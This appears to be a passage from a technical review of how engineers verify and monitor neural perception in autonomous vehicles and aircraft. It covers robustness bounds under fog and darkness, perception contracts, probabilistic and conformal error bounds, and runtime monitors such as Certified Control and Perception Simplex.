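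The researchers then calculated how much steering error the car could tolerate. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If a car with wheelbase *L* and speed *v* steers wrongly by a small angle *e* for *T* seconds, it drifts sideways by about *v*²*T*²*e*/2*L*. They set *T* to 1.85 seconds, so at this speed an error of about 0.84 degrees takes the car to the edge of its lane.

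For each combination of network and condition, the researchers took the largest possible deviation at every position and averaged these values over the lap. They called a case certified if the average stayed within 0.84 degrees in both directions, so certification here means only that the bound met this limit. They had tried using the single worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

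Finally, they compared the verdicts with three simulated laps per case. The four cases in clear weather are uninformative, because the deviation from a clear image is then zero by definition. The other 12 are:

| Road | Training images | Condition | Furthest from lane centre | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear | Night | Left the lane | No |
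| Highway | Clear | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear | Fog | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 0.30 m | No |
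| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases and left it in five of the seven uncertified ones. The method therefore missed no failures and raised two apparent false alarms.

Those two alarms arose because the average allows a different strength at every position, so the fog may be thick at one point and almost gone at the next. The researchers found actual sequences of strengths for which the average deviation was 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The network really does produce these outputs, so the bounds weren't too loose. But in the simulated laps the fog was equally thick everywhere. Patchy fog is possible on a real road, though it is much harder to imagine darkness changing every few metres.

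On the arterial, the clear-trained network stayed within the deviation limit at full-strength fog and low sun but exceeded it at intermediate strengths. In fog, its average deviation was 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times at *s* = 0.41, the worst uniform strength. In low sun, the deviation was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at *s* = 0.60. A check at full strength alone would have certified both cases. As with the tiny network at the start, results at the ends of the range did not show what happened in the middle.

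### From a steering angle to a lane

At each recorded position, no blend of the two images can move the steering beyond the bounds CROWN calculated, apart from rounding errors. The conclusion drawn from these bounds, that the car stays in its lane, is much less certain.

The recorded positions are about 14 metres apart, and the proof doesn't cover images from the road between them. Nor does it cover images from a car that has drifted half a metre to the left, even though drifting was the researchers' concern. Covering these images requires a closed-loop proof, in which the car's movement changes the next image.

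Averaging can hide a local problem. Suppose fog has no effect at 120 of the arterial lap's 133 positions, but can push the steering left by five times the limit at the other 13, which are consecutive. The average is then 0.49 times the limit, so the case is certified. That stretch takes about 20 seconds to drive, but by the researchers' formula, the car would use up its 0.668 metres in less than a second.

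The limit also allots the whole 0.668 metres to deviation caused by fog or darkness, which assumes that the car otherwise drives perfectly. With the mixed-trained network, the car on the arterial strayed 0.40 metres from the centre even in clear weather. This may be why the network's certified case in low sun came so close to failing. In that case, the car used the entire available width, to two decimal places.

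The researchers fitted the 1.85-second figure on the highway, by looking at how much average deviation made laps begin to fail. The agreement between proof and driving there partly results from that fit, although they report that the verdicts stay the same over a fairly wide range of values. The arterial is a fairer test because they kept the same value. Only one of its six informative cases was certified, the one with no margin.

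Some results are sensitive to this number. With 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85, the clear-trained network's deviation in the worst uniform fog on the arterial would fall just within the limit. More puzzlingly, the same network left its lane on every lap in full fog, where its calculated deviation was only 0.69 times the limit. The excessive deviation at *s* = 0.41 can't explain those failures, because nobody drove at that strength. The averaged deviation must have left out something that affected the driving. Ghalan and colleagues describe their evidence for failures at intermediate strengths as preliminary and plan to test for them by driving.

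An equal blend of a clear image and a foggy one shows distant objects more clearly than fog of half the density would. Suppose full fog lets through 1% of the light from a distant lorry. By the fog formula, fog of half the density would let through 10%, leaving the lorry barely visible. The blend keeps about 50%, so the lorry is easy to see. A proof about the blends therefore covers many images that no fog would produce, and may omit images that moderate fog would produce.

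The criterion Ghalan and colleagues use is an average, so the worst combination of strengths is the worst strength at each position. With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, running the network on 1,330 images would find it, even though there are, as they point out, 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive. Their bound takes a few minutes to compute and adds certainty about the strengths between those ten. If only one condition varies, trying a thousand strengths at each position would take little compute and would probably give nearly the same answer. The advantage of proof grows with the number of conditions, because a fine grid over fog, glare, dirt and camera angle together soon has too many points to test.

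For now, the method looks most useful for choosing which conditions to drive in next. It flagged all five failures without any driving in those conditions, and it suggested testing intermediate strengths that an ordinary test plan would have left out.

### Stable is not the same as correct

Most proofs about camera networks show that an output changes little when the image changes. If a network labels a pushchair as a litter bin, a verifier may be able to produce a valid proof that it will make the same mistake for every small change to the pixels. In the Western Michigan study, a network that steers straight ahead whatever the camera shows would receive perfect certificates for fog, night and low sun, because its steering would always match its steering in clear weather. The problem would appear only when the network drove the clear lap.

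Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that resistance to small changes is only one of the properties that matter. They suggest starting from the requirements of the driving task, for example that objects should not vanish between images. Logics for perceived scenes can express such requirements, but Fulton and colleagues found that the tools for image networks did not handle sequences of images.

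A proof of stability can still help prove correct recognition if a person confirms what the image shows. Suppose someone confirms that a photograph shows a pedestrian and that the network labels it correctly. If a verifier then proves that the label can't change within a certain set of images, and every image in the set still shows the pedestrian, the network labels all of them correctly. This works well for tiny pixel changes, but not for fog thick enough to hide the pedestrian. The image then contains no evidence of her, so the network should report that the area is hidden, and it would be wrong to require the label to stay the same.

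Mitra and colleagues explain why verification tools can't prove by themselves that a network's output is accurate. The tools compare the output with the network's input, but accuracy depends on whether the output matches the true scene, which someone has to add because it is not part of the input.

One group of VNN-COMP tasks combines two networks, a generator and an estimator. The generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a small image of a vehicle at that distance. The estimator then estimates the distance from the image. Because the intended distance is an input, a verifier can check that the estimate is close to it for a range of distances and surroundings. But the proof covers only generated images, and the two networks were trained together. If the generator draws a vehicle at 20 metres as it would look at 25, and the estimator has learned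 to answer 20, the two will agree even though a real vehicle that looks the same would be 25 metres away.

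## How can a safety proof allow for perception errors?

Verification tools can show that a camera network's output is stable, but they can't compare it with the true scene. Engineers can instead leave the network out of the proof. They measure how far its estimates are from the true values, then prove that the rest of the car stays safe for every error up to that size.

### Perception contracts

Hsieh, Astorga, Mitra and their colleagues developed this idea into the perception contract. A contract *M* gives the set of estimates that perception may return for each true state. For example, if the true gap to the car in front is 40 metres, *M* might permit any estimate between 37 and 43 metres.

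*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions. The first is conformance, which means that *M* permits the software's estimate in every state and environment under consideration. The second is correctness, which means that the rest of the system meets its safety requirement even if perception always returns the worst estimate that *M* permits. If both conditions hold, the real system is safe, because the model can do anything the real system can do.

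Researchers can check correctness mathematically with older verification methods, but they have to measure conformance empirically. They collect images for which they know the true state, usually from a simulator, and count how often the estimate falls within the contract.

A contract can be more flexible than a single limit on the error, because it can permit a larger error while forbidding a smaller one. Suppose a car is 0.5 metres to the left of the lane's centre. If it estimates that it is 1.2 metres to the left, it steers right too sharply, but it can correct this a moment later. If it estimates that it is 0.1 metres to the right, the error is slightly smaller, but the car steers further left, towards the edge.

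Lane keeping was also one of the first applications. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) studied a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car, that used a network called LaneNet to detect the lane. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers in this line of work let software choose the contract. The software considers only contracts that make the safety proof succeed, and picks the one that agrees best with the recorded estimates. The car is then proven to stay in its lane as long as the network's estimates satisfy the contract, but how often they do remains uncertain. The 2021 study mapped how often they did across the car's possible positions and headings. It also examined how the result depends on the conditions in the sample and on the exact requirement.

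### How much extra distance does a following car need?

The simplest contract is a fixed limit on the error. In the earlier RSS example of two cars travelling at 20 m/s, a possible error of 2 m/s in the front car's speed raised the safe distance from 40.4 to 45.1 metres. If the true gap could also be up to 3 metres shorter than the measured gap, the rear car may continue only if the measured gap is at least 48.1 metres.

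The extra 7.7 metres are acceptable at this speed, but a fixed error limit adds too much distance in slow traffic. At 5 m/s, the safe distance is only 5.7 metres, and a 3-metre margin for the gap alone would increase it by half. A camera usually judges short distances better than long ones, so a contract might instead limit the error to 6% of the true gap. That still allows an error of 3 metres at a distance of 50 metres, but at 5 m/s the car would need to measure a gap of only 6.0 metres. Mitra and colleagues consider a single error limit too restrictive when the environment varies a lot.

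No margin covers a vehicle that the software never detects. If the software misses the car in front but detects a lorry 120 metres ahead, it applies the formula to the lorry and may hit the car.

To cover this case, the proof needs a contract about detection, for example that the software always detects a vehicle within 40 metres. With the reaction time, acceleration and braking from the example, a car can stop within 40 metres from about 54 km/h. A proof could therefore show that a car travelling at up to that speed avoids stationary vehicles, even in fog that hides everything further away. But the contract is a claim about every vehicle the car will meet, and one overturned lorry that the network doesn't recognise makes it false. Test data can show only that such misses are rare in the tested conditions.

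### Shrinking the conditions until the proof works

Perception is more accurate in some conditions than in others, so researchers can use contracts to find a safe operational design domain (ODD). Li and colleagues automated this search with software that starts with a wide range of conditions, including a nominal one in which the system works. The software samples images across the range, fits a contract to the estimates, and computes every position the vehicle could reach with the estimates the contract permits. If all of these positions meet the safety requirement, the search ends. If only some do, the software divides the starting positions into smaller groups, discards conditions in which perception performs badly, and tries again. If none of the positions reachable at some moment meet the requirement, it reports a counterexample.

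The team mainly tested an automated landing system it had created with industry partners. The aircraft was simulated, but the perception code was real. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and direction. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown and has to stay inside a corridor that narrows as it descends. The conditions were the brightness of ambient light and the sun's angle.

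After 12 rounds, the software had found an irregularly shaped set of conditions for which the proof succeeded. When ambient light was nearly normal and the sun was at about 14 to 23 degrees, glare hid the runway points and the system was unreliable. The system worked at the same sun angles in much dimmer ambient light, because the sun supplied the missing brightness. An ODD that set separate limits on ambient light and sun angle would have to either include the unreliable combination or exclude the one that worked.

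Simulated landings were consistent with the result. All 30 landings under the accepted conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 under the rejected conditions left it. In a second experiment, a drone had to fly through a series of gates in varying fog and light. It succeeded in all 20 flights under the accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 under the rejected ones.

The proof is weaker than these results suggest. It requires every estimate to be within the contract, but only 92.4% were in the data for the landing system, and only 72.4% in the data for the drone. In the 30 test landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates were within the contract. That still leaves an average of 14 violations per landing, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a typical landing. One aircraft left the region that the software had computed, although it stayed in the corridor. The evidence that the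 system is safe under the accepted conditions is therefore partly the 30 successful landings, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

Li and colleagues give a formula for how many samples are needed. With *n* independent samples, the true conformance rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) below the measured one. For a difference of one percentage point and 99.9% confidence, this requires about 34,500 samples, and the team used 40,000. The formula strictly applies only to a contract fixed before the samples were collected, but the software fitted the contract to those same samples, so the separate test landings are better evidence. More importantly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the figures are valid only if the conditions in use have the same distribution as the samples.

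### Which errors would be harmless?

Engineers can also work out what the rest of the system needs from a perception network before they have one. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that models the vehicle and its controller, lets perception return any estimate in any state, and automatically derives the conditions on perception that keep the system safe. These conditions are the weakest possible assumptions, since they rule out only behaviour that could lead to a safety violation.

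For example, a car might be on the left, in the middle or on the right of its lane. It moves one step right if perception returns "left", moves one step left if perception returns "right", and goes straight on if perception returns "middle". The car leaves the lane only if perception returns "right" when it is on the left, or "left" when it is on the right. The weakest assumption about perception that guarantees the car stays in its lane therefore rules out only those two errors.

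A network that always returns "middle" satisfies this assumption. The car might follow the left edge of its lane forever, but it would never cross that edge. Real cars drift, so a realistic model would need a stronger assumption, but the example shows that perception can be good enough for a safety proof without being accurate.

Researchers applied the method to an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. The assumptions can serve as requirements for training and testing a network. They can also be checked during operation, but only if they are restated in terms of the network's estimates, because the true position is unknown. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts can't quantify how safe a system is when perception doesn't meet them, so the method doesn't help if a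 network occasionally violates the assumptions.

### From a table of mistakes to a probability

Watson and colleagues instead calculate how often perception errors lead to a failure. They start with a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network returned each possible answer for each true state. Dividing each count by the total for its true state gives a probability. These probabilities, combined with a model of the controller and the vehicle, form a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Software can then compute the probability of ever reaching a failure state. The network's size doesn't affect the calculation, because the model contains only the network's answers.

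The choice of confusion matrix matters because a detector's accuracy varies with conditions. Mitra and colleagues describe work on a car approaching a pedestrian that uses separate matrices for different distances. Watson and colleagues use separate matrices for different environments, which they call scenarios. Their main example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system, which estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway's centre line. It estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but in only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was slightly left of the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated both correctly 475 times in bright images and 125 times in dark ones. In dark images, it also placed the aircraft on the centre line but pointing to one side 765 times.

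The researchers reduced the aircraft's position to five bands and its heading to three, and defined a failure as straying more than 8 metres or 35 degrees. Each scenario lasted 20 time steps. If the aircraft was at least 90% likely to start in the central band and pointing roughly straight ahead, the probability of failure over two scenarios was at most:

| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
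| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table gives a misleading figure because it models the light as changing at random from one step to the next. In reality, darkness persists across steps, so the aircraft gets one bad estimate after another.

Separate scenarios are also easy to combine. The software analyses each one once and multiplies the results for any sequence. If no scenario fails with a probability above ε and each leaves the vehicle in a suitable state for the next, the probability of failure over *k* scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)*ᵏ*, whatever their order. Watson and colleagues proved this with ε = 30.6% for an arbitrary mixture of bright and dark scenarios. After ten scenarios, the bound is 97%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

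The method was more informative for a simulated racing car with lidar. The upper bound on the car's probability of failure was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. Its controller completes every sequence of turns if perception is perfect and the car starts out straight, so engineers would know to improve perception in left turns. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the exact probabilities too literally because the models are highly simplified.

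### Thirty-six misses an hour

These models still assume that errors in successive time steps of a scenario are independent given the vehicle's state. This is a serious weakness, because the error rate per frame is a poor measure of danger unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second and misses the car in front in 0.1% of them. It would score 99.9% on a frame-by-frame test, but on average it would miss the car in 36 of the 36,000 frames it processes each hour. Isolated misses may do no harm, because tracking software can bridge a tenth of a second. But if all 36 occur in a row, the detector loses the car in front for 3.6 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 72 metres.

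If misses were independent, they would almost never last a whole second, since the probability of ten in a row is 0.001¹⁰. But misses often have a lasting cause, such as low sun or an unusual trailer. If each miss has a 90% chance of leading to another in the next frame, the average run of misses lasts ten frames. The same 36 misses per hour then form 3.6 runs, about 39% of which last a second or longer, so the system would miss the car in front for at least a second about 1.4 times per hour.

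A designer can allow for short gaps in detection by assuming a longer response time. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds in the RSS example covers one second without detection, but increases the safe distance from 40.4 to 73.4 metres. This helps only if the software had detected the car before the gap and kept that distance.

Correlation between sensors also matters. If a camera and a radar each miss the car in front in 0.1% of frames, and their errors are independent, both miss it in one frame in a million, or about once every 28 hours. If the radar fails in a tenth of the frames in which the camera fails, both miss it 3.6 times per hour, a hundred times as often. Multiplying the two error rates is justified only if someone has measured how often the sensors fail together. Mitra and colleagues note that many verification methods treat every image separately, and they leave models of perception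 over time to future work.

### Error bounds for a whole run

Conformal prediction can handle errors that are correlated over time if each data point is an entire run rather than a single frame. In its basic form, it turns a sample of past errors into a bound for the next one. For example, an engineer who has measured 99 errors can sort them and take the 95th smallest as the bound. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound. For *N* errors and an acceptable failure rate α, the bound is the error in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ of the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up.

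The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the network works or how its errors are distributed, but the new case must be exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Errors from a snowstorm are not exchangeable with errors from dry days. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the driving is at night, a 95% bound may hold in 98.9% of cases by day and only 60% at night.

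Successive perception errors in a drive depend on each other, so engineers can't treat frames as exchangeable. They could calculate a separate error bound for each time step, but for all the bounds to hold across 50 steps with 95% probability, each would have to hold with 99.9% probability, which makes the bounds very loose. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) instead let the bound depend on where the vehicle is. They divide its possible positions into regions, take the largest error from each recorded run in each region, and apply conformal prediction to these maxima. The permitted failure rates of the regions add up to 5%, so all the bounds hold for an entire run with at least 95% probability. Reachability analysis then computes everywhere the vehicle could go if perception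 errors stay within the bounds.

One of the two examples is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. Perception is much worse near the corner, so the error bound is looser there and tighter elsewhere. The analysis showed that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with just under 20 for the best method whose bounds vary with time. In separate test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 97.5% of the time. The improvement was larger in the other example, Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. With seven regions, the computed ranges of positions were about 21% narrower in total, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. Verifying five seconds of the racing car's driving took 212 hours.

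In the Mountain Car example, the researchers blurred the images after training the network, to imitate a change in conditions. The bounds still held for about 95% of runs, but the calibration images had the same blur as the test images. The experiment shows that conformal prediction can give a valid bound for a network that performs badly, if the calibration data contain the same problem. It doesn't show whether the bounds would hold if the blur first appeared on the road, after calibration.

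A 95% guarantee would also be far too weak for public roads, although exceeding an error bound doesn't necessarily cause a crash. Stricter guarantees require more data, and for a failure rate of one in a million, the rule gives a finite bound only with at least 999,999 calibration runs. If each run lasts an hour, that is 114 years of driving in the conditions where the car will operate, with a reliable record of the true scene throughout.

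### Generated images in place of the camera

Contracts and statistical bounds treat the perception network as a black box. A more ambitious approach includes the network in the proof, along with a model of the camera. Mitra and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained a generative network to produce the image that an aircraft's camera would capture from a given position on a taxiway. They then connected it to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's state and a few numbers that vary the picture as input, instead of an image with thousands of pixels. Existing tools can verify such a network in closed loop.

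As in the VNN-COMP tasks with a generator, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The researchers therefore measured how many plausible images the generator can reproduce, and this result is again empirical. Later work analyses several time steps together so that the overestimates in each step accumulate more slowly.

Geometry can replace the generator if the scene is simple enough. Another team built roads out of triangles and calculated exactly which image a simple camera would capture from each position. Many positions produce the same image, so the software can group them and examine each image only once. This removes any doubt about the generator, but the largest scenes took about an hour and had only 800 triangle edges, far fewer than a single car in a modern computer game.

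### Correcting estimates during the drive

A contract maps the true state to the possible estimates, but a moving car has only the estimate. It therefore needs an inverse contract, which gives all the true states that could have produced that estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned one for a quadcopter's vision system. Their control software allowed for every position the inverse contract gave and landed the quadcopter safely on a pad. The baseline software, which had no inverse contract, failed to land it safely.

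*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. The car estimates its position in the lane with LaneNet, detects the vehicle ahead with the object detector YOLO, and uses the RSS formula to decide when to brake. The team recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates in 20 kinds of weather and used them to train another network, which returns a set of possible true states for any estimate. As the car drives, the software picks the most dangerous state in the set, and the controller acts as if it were the true one.

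The researchers tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With its own perception, it was safe only in the nine with clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe. It increased driving time by only 2.8% on average, so the improvement didn't come from the car barely moving.

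In each of the remaining 12, the set of possible states at some point left out the true state, so the safety theorem no longer applied. Nine of the 12 involved the same steering controller, and none involved a second controller that drove on the same roads in the same weather. The controller affects which images the camera captures next, so a set that is reliable with one controller may be unreliable with another.

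The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in a more dangerous state is safe in every less dangerous one. This is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle in front, since braking hard enough for a 20-metre gap is also hard enough for a 25-metre gap. It is less convincing for steering. Miao and colleagues illustrate risk by the distance from the lane's centre, but by that measure a car near the left edge and a car near the right edge are equally at risk, even though they have to steer in opposite directions.

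Working backwards is hardest when the estimate is that there is no vehicle. In one of the foggy scenes, YOLO failed to detect a vehicle. If the car always allowed for such a miss, it would have to crawl along even an empty road, but if it ignored the possibility, it would drive into any vehicle it missed.

### How the methods compare

The methods differ mainly in how they represent the surroundings, and this largely determines what they can guarantee.

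| Method | Model of the surroundings | Guarantee | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | Samples from a chosen range of conditions | Safe in every case if perception conforms | Simulated landing aircraft and 12-variable drone |
| Weakest assumptions | None: perception may return anything | Safe in every case if the network meets the assumptions | Taxiing aircraft |
| Confusion matrices | One table of errors per environment | Probability of failure | Taxiing aircraft with a 24-layer network |
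| Generated images | Network that draws camera images | Safe for every image the generator can draw | Taxiing aircraft |
| Geometric camera | Scene built from triangles | Safe in the modelled scene | Simulated vehicle, 800 triangle edges |
| Conformal bounds | Recorded runs | Computed region contains at least 95% of runs | Simulated racing car at one-tenth scale |
| Correction while driving | Samples from 20 kinds of weather | Safe in every case if the true state is in the set | Simulated car following another |

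All of these systems are much simpler than a car in city traffic. Most involve a single vehicle that must follow a line, a corridor or a track, and the only other road user in the 2026 study is the vehicle ahead. The estimates are mostly positions and angles, which can be wrong by a small amount. Confusion matrices can also handle errors about the kind of object, such as when the software labels a pushchair as a litter bin, but they give only probabilities.

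The proof of correctness refers only to the contract, so it remains valid when developers retrain their networks, as they do regularly. They still have to measure each new version's conformance with new data.

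## Can the car detect that it has misread the scene or left its domain?

A moving car can't directly check whether a perception contract holds, because it has no access to the true scene. It can look for indirect evidence of a mistake, such as raw sensor readings that don't fit the perceived scene or conflicting readings from two sensors. A component that does this during the drive is called a runtime monitor. Runtime monitors are difficult to design, because one simple enough to verify may not model traffic well enough to judge the scene, and making it as good as the main software at interpreting the scene may make it just as hard to verify.

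### Evidence that a small program can check

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to keep the monitor small. The car's unverified main software proposes an action and submits a certificate containing sensor readings meant to show that the action is safe. The monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence isn't good enough. Each sensor signs its readings digitally, so the main software can leave readings out but can't invent them.

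The main example is driving through falling snow. If a lidar pulse comes back from a point 40 metres away, nothing solid stood between the sensor and that point. If such points cover the whole cross-section of the lane, with only small gaps between them, there can't be a large obstacle in front of them. Snowflakes complicate this because they reflect some pulses from just ahead of the car. A simple monitor that brakes whenever a tenth of the points are close might brake for snow and still miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer points than that.

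In Certified Control, the main software deals with the snow. It treats points with few neighbours as snowflakes and leaves them out of the certificate. The monitor has no rules about snow and checks only three conditions:

- Every point in the certificate is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the space the car needs.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

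Suppose the certificate may not contain gaps wider than 20 centimetres, and a child 40 centimetres wide is standing in the lane, closer than the stopping distance. If the main software includes the child's reflections in the certificate, the monitor rejects it because those points are too close. If the software misclassifies the reflections as snow and leaves them out, the monitor rejects the certificate because the resulting gap is too wide.

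The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the lane beyond the confetti was clear. The team then laid out plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the main software so that it wrongly filtered out the cables. The monitor rejected the certificate, as intended. The monitor has only 32 lines of code, while the software that prepares the certificates has 2,162, most of them from standard libraries. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly. They also used Z3, an automatic solver, to confirm that the checks rule out large obstacles for certificates with up to 100 points.

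The guarantee covers only the size of an obstacle, so the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it could miss a pole thinner than the permitted gap. The monitor also needs the lane's position. Jackson and colleagues designed separate certificates for lane lines but had not yet verified the code that checks them. Even a correct certificate shows only that the lane is clear now. In the earlier zebra crossing example, the pushchair is at the kerb, outside the lane, so the monitor would let the car drive past at full speed. The researchers suggest adding richer conditions, such as those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), but the main software would then have to supply evidence about other road users too. An end-to-end network that produces only steering commands has no explicit reasoning from which to build a certificate.

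### A second detector with known limits

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the safety monitor its own obstacle detector. The design extends Simplex, an older arrangement in which a simple, reliable controller takes over when a complex one fails. Simplex protects against bad decisions but not against perception errors, because both controllers normally rely on the same perceived scene. Perception Simplex therefore runs a second, simpler perception program alongside the neural network, and the car takes corrective action if the network has missed an obstacle the car might hit.

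The second program can be simple because avoiding a collision requires less information than driving well. The car has to know where a solid object is, but not what it is. It can safely underestimate the distance to an obstacle, but overestimates need a strict limit. It doesn't have to detect a vehicle behind a wall if it detects the wall. The researchers concentrate on missed obstacles because public reports on four fatal crashes involving automated or assisted driving showed that, in three of them, the software had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the vehicle's path. The fourth was the crash in Tempe.

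Their detector, Depth Clustering, uses geometry. A lidar sensor sends out beams at different angles, one above the other. On a flat road, the points where neighbouring beams land form a level line. Where the beams hit something upright, the line turns sharply upwards, and the program registers an obstacle if the angle changes by more than 10 degrees. Because engineers wrote this rule by hand, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles it detects. On level ground and with accurate measurements, the program always detects an upright obstacle hit by two neighbouring beams. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the change of angle also has to be large enough.

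For example, suppose neighbouring beams are a third of a degree apart. At 30 metres, they are about 17 centimetres apart in height, so at least two of them hit any upright obstacle taller than 35 centimetres. At 60 metres, the obstacle has to be 70 centimetres tall. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop within 60 metres from 86 km/h, but within 30 metres only from 58 km/h. The shorter the obstacles it has to stop for, the more slowly it must therefore drive. Regulators could choose the minimum obstacle height, and engineers could calculate the speed limit from it.

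The proof assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns to the sensor, but very dark, reflective or transparent surfaces can violate this. Certified Control is more cautious about dark surfaces, because missing reflections leave a gap in the certificate and the monitor blocks the action, whereas a program that looks for obstacles may find none. A surface that slopes at less than 10 degrees also counts as part of the road.

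By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A sensor with a range of 75 metres would reach 7.5 metres in haze, enough to stop from about 25 km/h. In dense fog it would reach 75 centimetres, and the guarantee would no longer apply at any speed, because the program needs at least one reflection from the road in front of an obstacle and the sensor's lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 metres away.

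The researchers tested the design in simulation by introducing detection faults, and report that it tolerated them predictably. The design can detect when the main software misses an obstacle, but not when it misclassifies one. If the main software labels the pushchair as a litter bin, both programs still register a solid object at the kerb, so they agree and the car doesn't give way.

### Which sensor is wrong?

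When two detectors disagree, at least one is wrong. Knowing which is wrong helps the car respond, because it may still be able to rely on the other. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, apply the theory of processors that test each other to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They compare the objects reported by Apollo's camera, lidar and radar programs and by a fourth program that merges the three results. For each of the six pairs of programs, they test whether both report the same number of objects in the area they both cover, whether matching objects are less than 2.5 metres apart, and whether matching objects are of the same kind.

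The number of faults that these 18 tests are guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are:

| Assumption about each test | Faults that the monitor can always identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever at least one of the compared results is faulty | Up to 5 |
| It may pass if all the compared results are faulty | Up to 3 |
| It may pass if any of them is faulty | None |

The last assumption is the most pessimistic, but it can be realistic. The test for missing objects only checks the number of objects, so if the camera program misses a pedestrian and reports a nonexistent object elsewhere, the count is correct and the test passes. The position test may still reveal the error, but it isn't guaranteed to.

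Antonante and colleagues therefore also tried methods that estimate the most likely faults from recorded examples. They used ten simulated scenarios, including an overturned truck and two turkeys walking into the road. Using data from one moment at a time, the best method classified 93.3% of the possible faults correctly, but it found only about 67% of the faults that had occurred. The first figure is higher because it includes faults correctly classified as absent, and most possible faults are absent at any given moment. For detecting only whether anything at all was wrong, a much simpler rule worked better. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the more sophisticated method.

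A scenario that the researchers had not used for training shows both the value of such a monitor and a weakness. A deer crosses a straight road in front of the car. The radar program detects it but the camera program doesn't, so a test fails and the monitor raises an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. But as the car gets closer, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. For a few metres, the camera and lidar programs both miss it. Their outputs match, so every test passes and the alarm stops until the radar detects the deer again.

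A car that resumed driving whenever the alarm stopped could still hit the deer. The researchers suggest that the test keep a record of the deer's presence and treat its disappearance as unlikely. This resembles the requirement on object history that Uber's software violated in Tempe. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave an average warning of 7.54 seconds. These encouraging results come from only one kind of scene in a simulator.

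### Actions that are safe either way

The car can also allow for perception errors without detecting them. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) combine conformal prediction with a shield, a table of the actions that are safe enough in each state. They compute the shield assuming perfect perception. Conformal prediction then turns the perception network's single answer into a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. The car may take only actions that the shield allows for every answer in the set.

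Suppose the set for an object at the crossing contains "litter bin" and "pushchair". Driving on at full speed is safe if the object is a bin but not if it is a pushchair, so the shield blocks it. Slowing down is safe in both cases. Sometimes no action is safe for every possibility. For example, the car should brake hard if a child is in the road, but hard braking is dangerous if the road is empty and a lorry is close behind. If the car can't rule out either case, the shield may block every action, and the researchers call the vehicle "stuck".

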